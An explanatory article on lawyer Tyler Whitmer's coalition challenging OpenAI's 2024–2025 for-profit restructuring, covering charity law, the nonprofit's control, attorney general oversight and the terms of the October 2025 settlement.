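# Tyler Whitmer and the legal challenge to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

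## Tyler Whitmer and how a charity came to control OpenAI

Tyler Whitmer is a US lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small nonprofit, in 2024. He is best known for a 2025 campaign to keep OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, under the control of the charity that had set up its business. OpenAI had proposed to end that control, and Whitmer and his allies asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change. In October 2025 OpenAI went ahead with a revised restructuring, on conditions it had agreed with the two officials.

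Whitmer practised commercial law for more than 15 years at Quinn Emanuel, a large US trial firm, first as an associate and then as a partner, according to the notice for his Harvard talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026). In a short biography on Manifund, a charitable funding site, he writes that he took "a hard look" at his work during the pandemic lockdown and quit. After some time off, he became general counsel of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed projects of the effective altruism movement. He joined just after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. He had expected a short part-time job but worked full-time for a year. He left in December 2023 and started on LASST, intending to use his courtroom experience against global catastrophic risks.

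LASST's profile on a donation site lists two main concerns, advanced AI and biotechnology, and describes a mix of public advocacy, public records requests and amicus briefs (arguments that an outsider to a case offers to the court). In one case, a New York trial court had dismissed a claim over the origins of COVID-19, partly on the ground that laboratory accidents are rare. LASST filed a brief on appeal, with Quinn Emanuel acting for free. It took no position on where the virus came from, but asked the judges to leave room for strict liability in future cases about risky pathogen research. Strict liability makes whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, even without negligence. LASST also runs a fund that pays the legal costs of people who blow the whistle on unsafe AI. AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for such insiders, describes the fund in detail.

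The staff is small and works remotely. LASST's January 2026 job notice, *Lawyer* (2026), mentions a chief executive (Whitmer), a programs director and an operations director, and advertises a position for a lawyer with at least three years of court experience. Ben Rashkovich, the senior counsel, previously worked in the Federal Trade Commission's technology enforcement division, according to his Tech Policy Press profile.

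Whitmer is a litigator, but he challenged OpenAI's restructuring mainly through letters to regulators. LASST lists no lawsuit of its own over the restructuring, though it says it helped write a brief for Encode, an AI policy group, in *Musk v. Altman*, the case in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, tried to block the change. Encode (2024) announced the brief on 29 December 2024, two days after OpenAI published its plan. The first of the letters, Not for Private Gain (2025), went to Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware in April 2025. Whitmer's name is fourth of more than thirty on it, after a former OpenAI employee, Page Hedley, and two members of Encode's staff, so the letter is evidence of what a coalition thought. Two long interviews he gave that year to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, are better sources for his own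 views.

### The charity and its purpose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Musk, worried that Google would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Google answered to shareholders and had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company. In a May 2015 email, which Whitmer and his co-signatories quote, Altman proposed an organisation in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while the staff earned something like startup pay.

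Donors funded OpenAI's first years, and the coalition puts their gifts at $130.5 million. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

The legal dispute centers on one sentence in the charity's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a Delaware corporation files with the state. Rob Wiblin read out the 2020 version in *OpenAI*, his November 2025 interview with Whitmer for 80,000 Hours. The corporation's specific purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research. The corporation may also support the safe development and distribution of the technology. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes, and no part of its income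 or assets may benefit a private person.

Whitmer and his co-signatories hold that building AGI is only a means to the charity's purpose. The distinction matters because a charity whose purpose was to build AGI could justify almost any change that helped it raise money and build faster. They quote Brockman's 2019 statement that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's own paraphrase of its mission that year gave building a more central role, saying it would ensure that AGI benefits humanity "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The certificate fits the coalition's reading better, since research appears only after the word "including" and nothing obliges the charity to build anything. But the wording still allows a board to decide in good faith that humanity is best off if OpenAI builds AGI first.

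Courts interpret such a document much like a contract. Delaware judges keep to the plain meaning unless the text is ambiguous. California judges will also consider outside evidence, such as what the founders said at the time, if the words can reasonably bear the meaning it supports. This probably explains why a letter to the two states' attorneys general includes so many old remarks by Altman and Brockman.

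Besides the certificate, OpenAI had a Charter, a public statement of the principles by which it meant to carry out the mission. The Charter said that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being the legal duty of those in charge to act for the people they serve. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, arguing that it had to work at the cutting edge to have any influence, but it would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. In the most unusual clause, the stop-and-assist commitment, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was. Even so, an ordinary company could not easily make such a promise, because keeping it might wipe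 out the shareholders' investment.

### The business under the charity

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not be enough to build AGI, which they estimated would take about $10 billion, mostly for computing power and staff. So they created a company, controlled by the charity, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced the arrangement in *OpenAI LP*, named after the new partnership. The charity ran the partnership as its general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, who put in money or work and shared in the returns. All of them agreed in writing that the duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.

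A profit cap limited investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the charity. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could collect around $10 billion in total. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI made profits that few companies have ever made, which it said it expected to do if it succeeded.

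OpenAI also limited conflicts of interest on the charity's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict, for example on payouts. In March 2019 the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and five outsiders. One of the five was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the investors. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the foundation's investment counted as a stake for him.

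Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that OpenAI's structure kept it on its long-term mission. He testified that the charity fully controlled the business and that its directors had to act for the mission, with humanity as the principal beneficiary. Most of the directors were independent and held no equity. Binding commitments capped profits. He also said that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", a point that became important later. Microsoft, the largest outside backer, had contractual rights to OpenAI's existing technology but not to AGI, so it could not have sold a system that the board declared to be AGI.

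OpenAI's legal structure grew more complex over time, and by 2025 the business was a limited liability company (LLC). TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) describes a chain in which the charity owned an intermediate company that controlled the for-profit side. For Whitmer, the important fact is that the charity was the LLC's manager. This gave it "direct and immediate control" of what the business did, he explained in his first interview, 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* (May 2025). If the company were about to release a model that looked unsafe, the charity's board could stop the release.

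Whitmer acknowledges a weakness in this evidence. The LLC's operating agreement, the contract that gave the charity these powers, was never public, so outsiders knew its contents only from OpenAI's website and from statements like Altman's testimony. That makes it hard to say exactly how much control the charity stood to lose.

In November 2023 the charity's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board's legal power did not protect it from investors and employees who wanted a different result.

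### Why two attorneys general had a say

A company's shareholders can sue its directors for neglecting their interests, but a charity has no shareholders. Its beneficiaries are members of the public, which in OpenAI's case means everyone in the world, and an ordinary member of the public usually has no right to sue a charity for straying from its purpose. US states make the attorney general responsible for holding charities to their purposes. Jennings had authority over OpenAI because the charity was incorporated in Delaware, and Bonta had authority because it held its charitable assets in California.

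The duty they enforce is stricter than the one that binds business directors. The coalition relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that clearly threatens those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. On the coalition's reading of Delaware law, directors cannot make such an act binding by voting for it, even if they have no personal interest in the deal. A high price would not be enough to justify selling the charity's means of pursuing its purpose either.

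The attorneys general had no comparable power over an AI company as such. They could only enforce the laws that apply to any business. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that their additional authority over OpenAI's products and models came from the charity, because the state supervised the charity's directors and the directors managed the LLC. If OpenAI separated the charity from the business, the attorneys general would keep their full powers over a grant-making foundation but lose most of their authority over the company building AGI.

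### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to do more or less that. The LLC would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit Delaware company whose founding document states a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of others the company affects. OpenAI proposed to use its existing mission as the stated benefit, so the change could look small.

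The proposed restructuring would have changed the directors' duty. A charity's board has to put the mission first, while a PBC's board, by default, weighs it against profit. Whitmer pointed out in May 2025 that this holds even if the company copies the charity's purpose word for word into its own certificate. Shareholders, who have the most to gain from favouring profit, would have a fiduciary claim on the new directors, but the public would not. The News International also reported at the time that PBC status alone does not guarantee that a company puts its mission above profit.

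A company can also give up PBC status. LASST reviewed the corporate filings of xAI, Musk's AI company, and found that it was no longer a PBC, although it had told the public and at least one court that it was. LASST concludes that the form is not a robust way to ensure safe AI. One case is weak evidence for that general claim, but it does show that a company can drop the status without much notice.

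OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise money. It wrote that its rivals were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional shares and "less structural bespokeness". In a court filing that the coalition quotes, OpenAI disclosed that recent investors had insisted on terms that would release them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission, a feature its leaders had advertised in 2019.

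Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would swap its existing economic interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI promised that this would make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The charity would hire its own leadership and staff and pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Whitmer noticed that this list did not mention AI safety, or making sure that AGI benefits everyone, which was the only reason the charity existed. He took the plan to mean that the charity would become a minority shareholder with no other tie to the business, though he also called the announcement "pretty bare bones". OpenAI had not said what percentage the charity would own, what would happen to the profit caps, who would govern AGI, or whether the new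 company would still be bound by the Charter.

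## The April and May 2025 letters against OpenAI's plans

Whitmer and his allies dated their first letter 17 April 2025 and published it on 23 April. Its four lead authors were Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Whitmer. The other signers included the Harvard law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and a Catholic social justice lobby. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former OpenAI employees among them, bringing the total to ten with Hedley. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that some of these people now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The group replied that none of them did.

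### The case against giving up control

Not for Private Gain argued that if OpenAI exists to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and builds AGI only as a means to that, then winning the race is not a good enough reason to weaken the charity. The letter objected that OpenAI had promised a higher standard than an ordinary company's, had benefited from being a charity, and now wanted to drop the promise under the kind of pressure the promise was meant to withstand. It did not claim that an ordinary company could never build AGI responsibly.

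The directors owe a special duty to the charitable purpose, and the coalition saw control of the business as the charity's best means of pursuing it. It argued that giving up control would threaten that purpose, and would therefore breach the directors' duty and exceed the charity's legal powers.

This test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which helps the coalition less than the quoted passages suggest. The directors of a family foundation had swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company in which they held large stakes, for shares in American Express. Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap and lost because the court found it fair. Just before the passage on the special duty, the court wrote that it cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by people running a charity. The rule about disinterested directors comes from a footnote, which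 puts the burden of proof on the attorney general.

The facts were also very different. The Kirby foundation gave away the profits from its investments, so it could exchange one portfolio for another and carry on as before. OpenAI's charity proposed to hand over the business through which it pursued its purpose, which is much closer to what the judges said a charity may not do. Bonta and Jennings would have had a serious case, though they might have lost.

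The coalition also argued that no price could make up for the loss, because money could no longer buy that much influence over a leading AI company. It asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit, set up to keep nuclear technology safe, that sells its control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 to pursue other charitable work. In a real precedent, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued when the trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell its stake in 2002, and a state court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. That ruling does not bind judges in Delaware or California.

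It was also unclear whether the charity would get anything for giving up control. The coalition pointed out that the charity already owned the economic interest it was to swap for shares, so the wealth OpenAI promised it was not payment for control.

The coalition listed six safeguards at stake, most of them from Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, and updated the list in May:

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
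|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
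| The stop-and-assist commitment applies | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The coalition also cited a 2019 online exchange in which someone asked Brockman why OpenAI had not simply become a PBC. He answered that the company had needed to "custom-write rules" on a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

At the end of the letter, the coalition asked the attorneys general to demand answers to 13 questions, including what had changed since Altman praised the structure to the Senate, whether any directors would receive shares, and whether Microsoft would gain rights to AGI. It also asked them to stop the restructuring and preserve the safeguards. Because the safeguards had not kept management from trying to remove them, the coalition also wanted a stronger board, with its own staff and budget and a majority of directors who had no personal interest in the business. It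 asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision.

Goldman reported that OpenAI needed both attorneys general to approve its plan. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours in May that he did not think the law required their approval in advance. But they could sue, and Jennings had already told a court that she could seek an order to stop the deal. Whitmer thought that in practice OpenAI would not do anything they objected to.

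### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI set out its side in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a 13-page letter that its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May. They were responding to a 9 April petition from a different group, a coalition of California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations mainly concerned with the charity's assets. The letter does not reply directly to Whitmer's group, but it covers many of the same points.

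OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was its need for money. GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI also had to compete for researchers, and its rivals could offer them ordinary shares. Its lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable purpose.

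Whitmer's coalition accepted that competitiveness might matter, but only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI reaching AGI first. It doubted that, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and had failed to give its AGI safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised. OpenAI had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The coalition answered the argument that an American company must beat China by saying that OpenAI could give its computing power and staff to another American developer.

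The examples of misconduct also weaken the coalition's case, because they all happened while the charity was in control. The coalition answered in a footnote that the remedy for a broken commitment is to enforce it. That is a fair legal answer, but it depends on directors or attorneys general who are willing to act.

OpenAI's second reason was that investors wanted a simpler structure. Its lawyers told Bonta in a letter that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the existing structure. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, obtained the letter and noted that Bloomberg had earlier described one of those rounds as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can fill up even if some investors stay out. The coalition objected that investors' complaints about unfamiliar profit caps did not explain why the nonprofit had to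 lose control. OpenAI could have changed the caps and left the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit would be much richer, with a large stake in the PBC and access to its technology and staff. Whitmer's coalition replied that the nonprofit could already make grants and had given away more than $10 million in the 2020 fiscal year. It added that donors had not funded OpenAI to do general good works.

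OpenAI's lawyers described the charity's assets as principally its equity in the business. If that is right, a fair valuation of the shares would resolve most of the dispute. But Whitmer's coalition considered the charity's control of the business its most valuable asset, and valuing the shares would not protect that control.

### The May announcement and the second letter

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The LLC would still become a PBC with the same mission, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI would remove the profit caps, which had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not now that there were many strong competitors.

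Board chair Bret Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company. He also said SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading the latest round, had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025).

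This supports the coalition's April argument that OpenAI could raise money without ending nonprofit control. But investors may have accepted the new plan because they expected that control to be weak. According to Obsolete, SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed".

Whitmer recorded his first 80,000 Hours interview on 13 May, and the coalition published its second letter two days later. It had only five signers: Hedley, Whitmer, his LASST colleague Vivian Dong, Calvin, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book about PBCs. 80,000 Hours introduced the interview by calling OpenAI's concession "largely meaningless" and suggesting that the plan was a "Trojan horse" for investors. Whitmer was milder. He found the announcement encouraging but did not see it as a big shift, and he wanted to keep up the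 pressure. The signers wrote that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction".

Not for Private Gain made three objections. The first concerned the directors' duties. The LLC's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", but a PBC's directors would only have to balance mission and profit, whether the nonprofit or the investors had elected them.

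That is why the signers thought the power to replace directors would not be enough. Suppose the PBC's board puts profit before safety and the nonprofit fires it. The new directors would face the same facts and the same duty to balance, so they might conclude that the law requires the same decision, even if they expect to be fired for it too.

This argument probably goes too far. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors meet their duty if they know the facts, have no conflict of interest, and strike a balance that at least some sensible person would accept. New directors who wanted to put safety first would have wide discretion to do so. Whitmer himself cited courts' deference to company boards as a reason suits to enforce a public benefit are so hard to win. The same deference would make it hard for investors to punish a cautious board. Replacing directors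 can therefore help if the nonprofit finds people who care about the mission, but the default rules do not require them to put it first.

The second objection was that the nonprofit would have less control. It had managed the LLC, whereas shareholders of a corporation mostly elect directors and vote on fundamental changes. The signers quoted a Delaware ruling that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect". Press reports suggested that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors.

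OpenAI's lawyers answered that question in their letter to Bonta, dated the day the interview was released. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. It would also have to consent to a sale of the company or a change to its mission. Whitmer told Obsolete he was glad to hear about the power over directors, but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit had over the LLC.

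The remaining objection concerned enforcement. If the nonprofit had less control over the business, so would the attorneys general. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or a smaller stake if the company is listed on a stock exchange, can sue over how a public benefit corporation (PBC) balances profit against its public benefit. At OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion, 2% would have been worth about $6 billion. Whitmer said that no shareholder had won such a case in any reported decision. Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026).

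### An unsafe model under each structure

In the interview, Whitmer gave the example of a model that looks unsafe but is about to be released. Under the LLC structure, the charity's board could order the business to stop, and it would have to put the mission ahead of any money the model might make. If the board breached that duty by allowing the release, the attorneys general could take action against it.

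Under a default PBC, the company's own board would decide whether to release the model, after weighing the danger against the interests of shareholders and others affected. If the board approved the release, the nonprofit could not overrule it. At most, the nonprofit could replace the directors, if it had that power, and hope the new board acted in time. Once the model was out, the nonprofit could sue as a shareholder, but Whitmer warned that such cases can take years and that a court might not be able to undo the harm. He said the nonprofit would no longer have its "hand on the lever" and would only choose whose hand was there.

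The difference might be small at first. OpenAI told reporters on 5 May that the two boards would probably begin with the same members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business*. As directors of the PBC, those people could stop a release, although they would have to consider shareholders. The threat of dismissal might also make a separate board listen to the nonprofit. The difference would matter more if the boards came to have different members, or if the company acted before the nonprofit could replace directors. Under either structure, the nonprofit's directors would first have to learn about the danger, which is one reason the coalition had asked for regular reports to the board.

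### What OpenAI could change by contract

The five signers proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation say that officers and directors owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of all other interests. Unlike the LLC agreement, the certificate would be public, so future investors would know what they were agreeing to.

The signers also asked OpenAI to adopt one of two ways to enforce that duty. The first was to give the nonprofit at least the powers it had over the LLC, including the power to fire the PBC's executives and directors, and to protect those powers from later amendment or dilution. The second was to write another enforcement system into the certificate, as independent and strong as supervision by the attorneys general. Whitmer explained that the second option would need an outsider with a reason to defend the public, enough money to take on one of the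 world's largest companies, and no conflicts of interest. He thought it would be easier to keep the attorneys general in that role.

Whitmer was less sure than the letter's wording suggests that the certificate could always put the mission first. Delaware law defines a PBC by its duty to balance its mission against other interests, and a certificate cannot contradict the statute. Whitmer, who said he was not a corporate lawyer, thought some balancing would have to remain. He thought the certificate might put "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, especially in critical decisions such as whether a model is safe to release. Shareholders could still challenge such a clause in court.

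The signers said they were judging the plan by Delaware's default rules because OpenAI had published few details. Their letter is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI needed to add than of what the new company would be like. OpenAI could fix most of the loss of control by contract, for example by letting the nonprofit veto a release. That would also restore some of the attorneys general's influence, since they supervise the people who would use the veto. The directors' duties were harder to fix because the balancing rule is part of the statute. OpenAI had said it would remove the profit caps, so their loss did not depend on the default rules.

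In mid-May, the details were still under negotiation. It was reasonable to assume the defaults, since OpenAI had promised little beyond "control" and its investors had good reason to prefer ordinary terms. The final deal departed from the defaults in some important ways. For example, it gave the nonprofit the power to halt the release of a model, according to Not for Private Gain's *November Update*.

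## The October 2025 agreement and Whitmer's verdict on it

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta had agreed to a memorandum of understanding, dated 27 October, which neither side can end alone (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, which *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarises. The memorandum and the statement contain largely the same requirements. Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information.

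Whitmer, Hedley, Dong and Calvin responded in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), counting 20 concessions. Whitmer also recorded his second interview with 80,000 Hours on 4 November. The four signers compared eight parts of the structure:

| Component | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
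| Nonprofit control | Yes, as manager | No | Over safety and security; also appoints PBC directors and can remove them |
| Attorney general oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 requirements |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
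| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | Health and disease, and AI resilience |

The commitments on the Charter and independent directors are weaker than the table suggests. OpenAI must publish the Charter, but it did not put the stop-and-assist commitment in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The signers think the commitment would have to be there to bind the company. The PBC's board also decides for itself which directors are independent. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, counted four of the eight directors as plausibly not independent. One is Altman, an employee, and the other three run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth.

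### Safety decisions

Under the California memorandum, the PBC's directors must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any others. Suppose OpenAI's testers found that a new model could help someone build a weapon, and withholding it would cost $5 billion. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that cost, which an ordinary PBC's directors would weigh against the danger.

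This is more than Whitmer had expected in May, when he doubted that a certificate could remove the balancing duty that defines a PBC. The memorandum ties the rule to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change how a board exercises its powers. A shareholder could still challenge the rule in court.

The nonprofit also has a veto through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC can order safety measures and can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The PBC must provide the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

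At the time of the deal, the SSC had four part-time members. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Whitmer thought one could imagine a better team, but that it was reasonable to see this as quite a good one. He worried more about whether they would have their own staff, and said that leaving the job to four volunteers would be "a big failure mode".

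The extent of the veto is unclear. The memorandum does not define safety or security, and it describes the committee's powers only by reference to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published. Whitmer thought it was at least arguable that the SSC decides for itself what falls within its remit. If so, its four members could block almost any release.

The mission-only rule does not explicitly cover other business decisions, and the signers give lobbying as an example. If a proposed law would cost OpenAI money, its directors could probably consider that when deciding whether to lobby against it. The LLC agreement put the mission first in those decisions too.

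### Who chooses the directors

The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove directors, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, which at the time of the deal meant two directors.

Whitmer thought shareholders would find it hard to use this power to remove directors. The nonprofit owns 26% of the shares and would presumably vote to keep the directors it had appointed. Removal takes 66.7% of all shares, so holders of about 90% of the other 74% would have to vote for it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft owned roughly 27% when the deal closed, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, so the vote would fail if neither Microsoft nor the nonprofit supported it.

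The nonprofit would lose some of this protection if it sold shares to pay for grants, or if OpenAI issued new shares to others. If its stake fell to 15%, holders of about 78% of the other shares could remove a director. But only the nonprofit can appoint a replacement.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also joined the PBC's board, although OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. If the PBC's directors neglected the mission, most of the people with the power to dismiss them would be those same directors. The signers warned that if the shared directors were mainly loyal to the PBC, the nonprofit's power would protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft and do little for the public.

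OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Whitmer agreed that it could reduce friction if directors took their duty to the nonprofit seriously. But speaking only for himself, he said he would have preferred roughly the reverse, with about two shared directors and the rest independent.

The overlap between the nonprofit and PBC boards should do less harm on safety, where directors have to put the mission first on both boards. On other matters, the same person has to be loyal to the mission at the nonprofit but balance it against profit at the PBC.

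### AGI and Microsoft

On the day of the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft, whose rights had previously excluded AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft could also pursue AGI on its own or with other partners.

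After AGI is developed, the nonprofit keeps its safety veto and its power over directors, but the PBC can otherwise sell AGI like any other product, partly for the benefit of its investors. The signers called this "a poignant loss", though they recognised that nonprofit control of AGI would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to go public. Whitmer found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company OpenAI does not control.

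How much this matters depends on how AGI develops. If it arrives quickly and transforms the economy, the nonprofit may have given up its most important power. If AI improves gradually and people benefit by using ordinary products, the nonprofit might never have needed to take over. Whitmer gives the fast scenario enough weight that he said the loss of that power "stings for me personally", and he stressed that this was his own view.

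The old protection may also have been weaker than it sounded. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote a history of the AGI clause, discusses documents that appeared to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, Microsoft could have kept its rights to a very powerful system that was not yet highly profitable.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would no longer depend on its technological progress. The new terms gave OpenAI more commercial freedom but did not restore the nonprofit's authority over AGI.

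### The stake and the warrant

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That would take average growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the nonprofit would get. Lovely cites a report in The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion.

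In return, the nonprofit lost its right to profits above the caps, which could have been worth most of the company if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined. In an example Lovely bases on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI, OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion. The overwhelming majority would go to the nonprofit under the old caps, while a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant. These numbers are very speculative, but they show how the nonprofit could have made a bad trade even though its share of the equity rose from about 2% to 26%.

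The signers reached no firm verdict on the price because they did not know the terms of the warrant or the details of the latest caps. They said they would be pleased if the new package matched the expected value of the old one, but thought this unlikely. Whitmer was somewhat reassured that Jennings had hired her own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. He thought this made it hard for the warrant to be "embarrassingly small", but doubted the warrant was large enough to replace the caps.

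The signers also feared that the 15-year deadline would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The SSC is part of the nonprofit, so its members might hesitate to delay a model if they thought this could cost the nonprofit a huge payout. The mission-only rule forbids them to consider the payout, but the prospect of it could still bias their judgment.

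OpenAI's description of the warrant makes this less worrying. The payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the nonprofit gains nothing extra if the price reaches the target early. A delay of a few months in 2026 would probably have little effect on the price in 2040, unless it let a rival take a lasting lead. The old caps also gave the nonprofit a financial interest in enormous success, though without a deadline.

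### Three baselines

Whitmer's verdict depends on what he compares the deal with. He had "no doubt" that it was better than the December 2024 plan, and he thought there was a reasonable argument that it was also better than the old structure as it had worked in practice. But compared with what OpenAI was founded to be, he called it "just a bad deal". The joint statement similarly describes the outcome as a substantial improvement on the first plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

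Whitmer warned against using only the December plan as the baseline. He suggested that OpenAI might have made an extreme opening offer so that its critics would later celebrate a compromise, though he did not know whether that was true.

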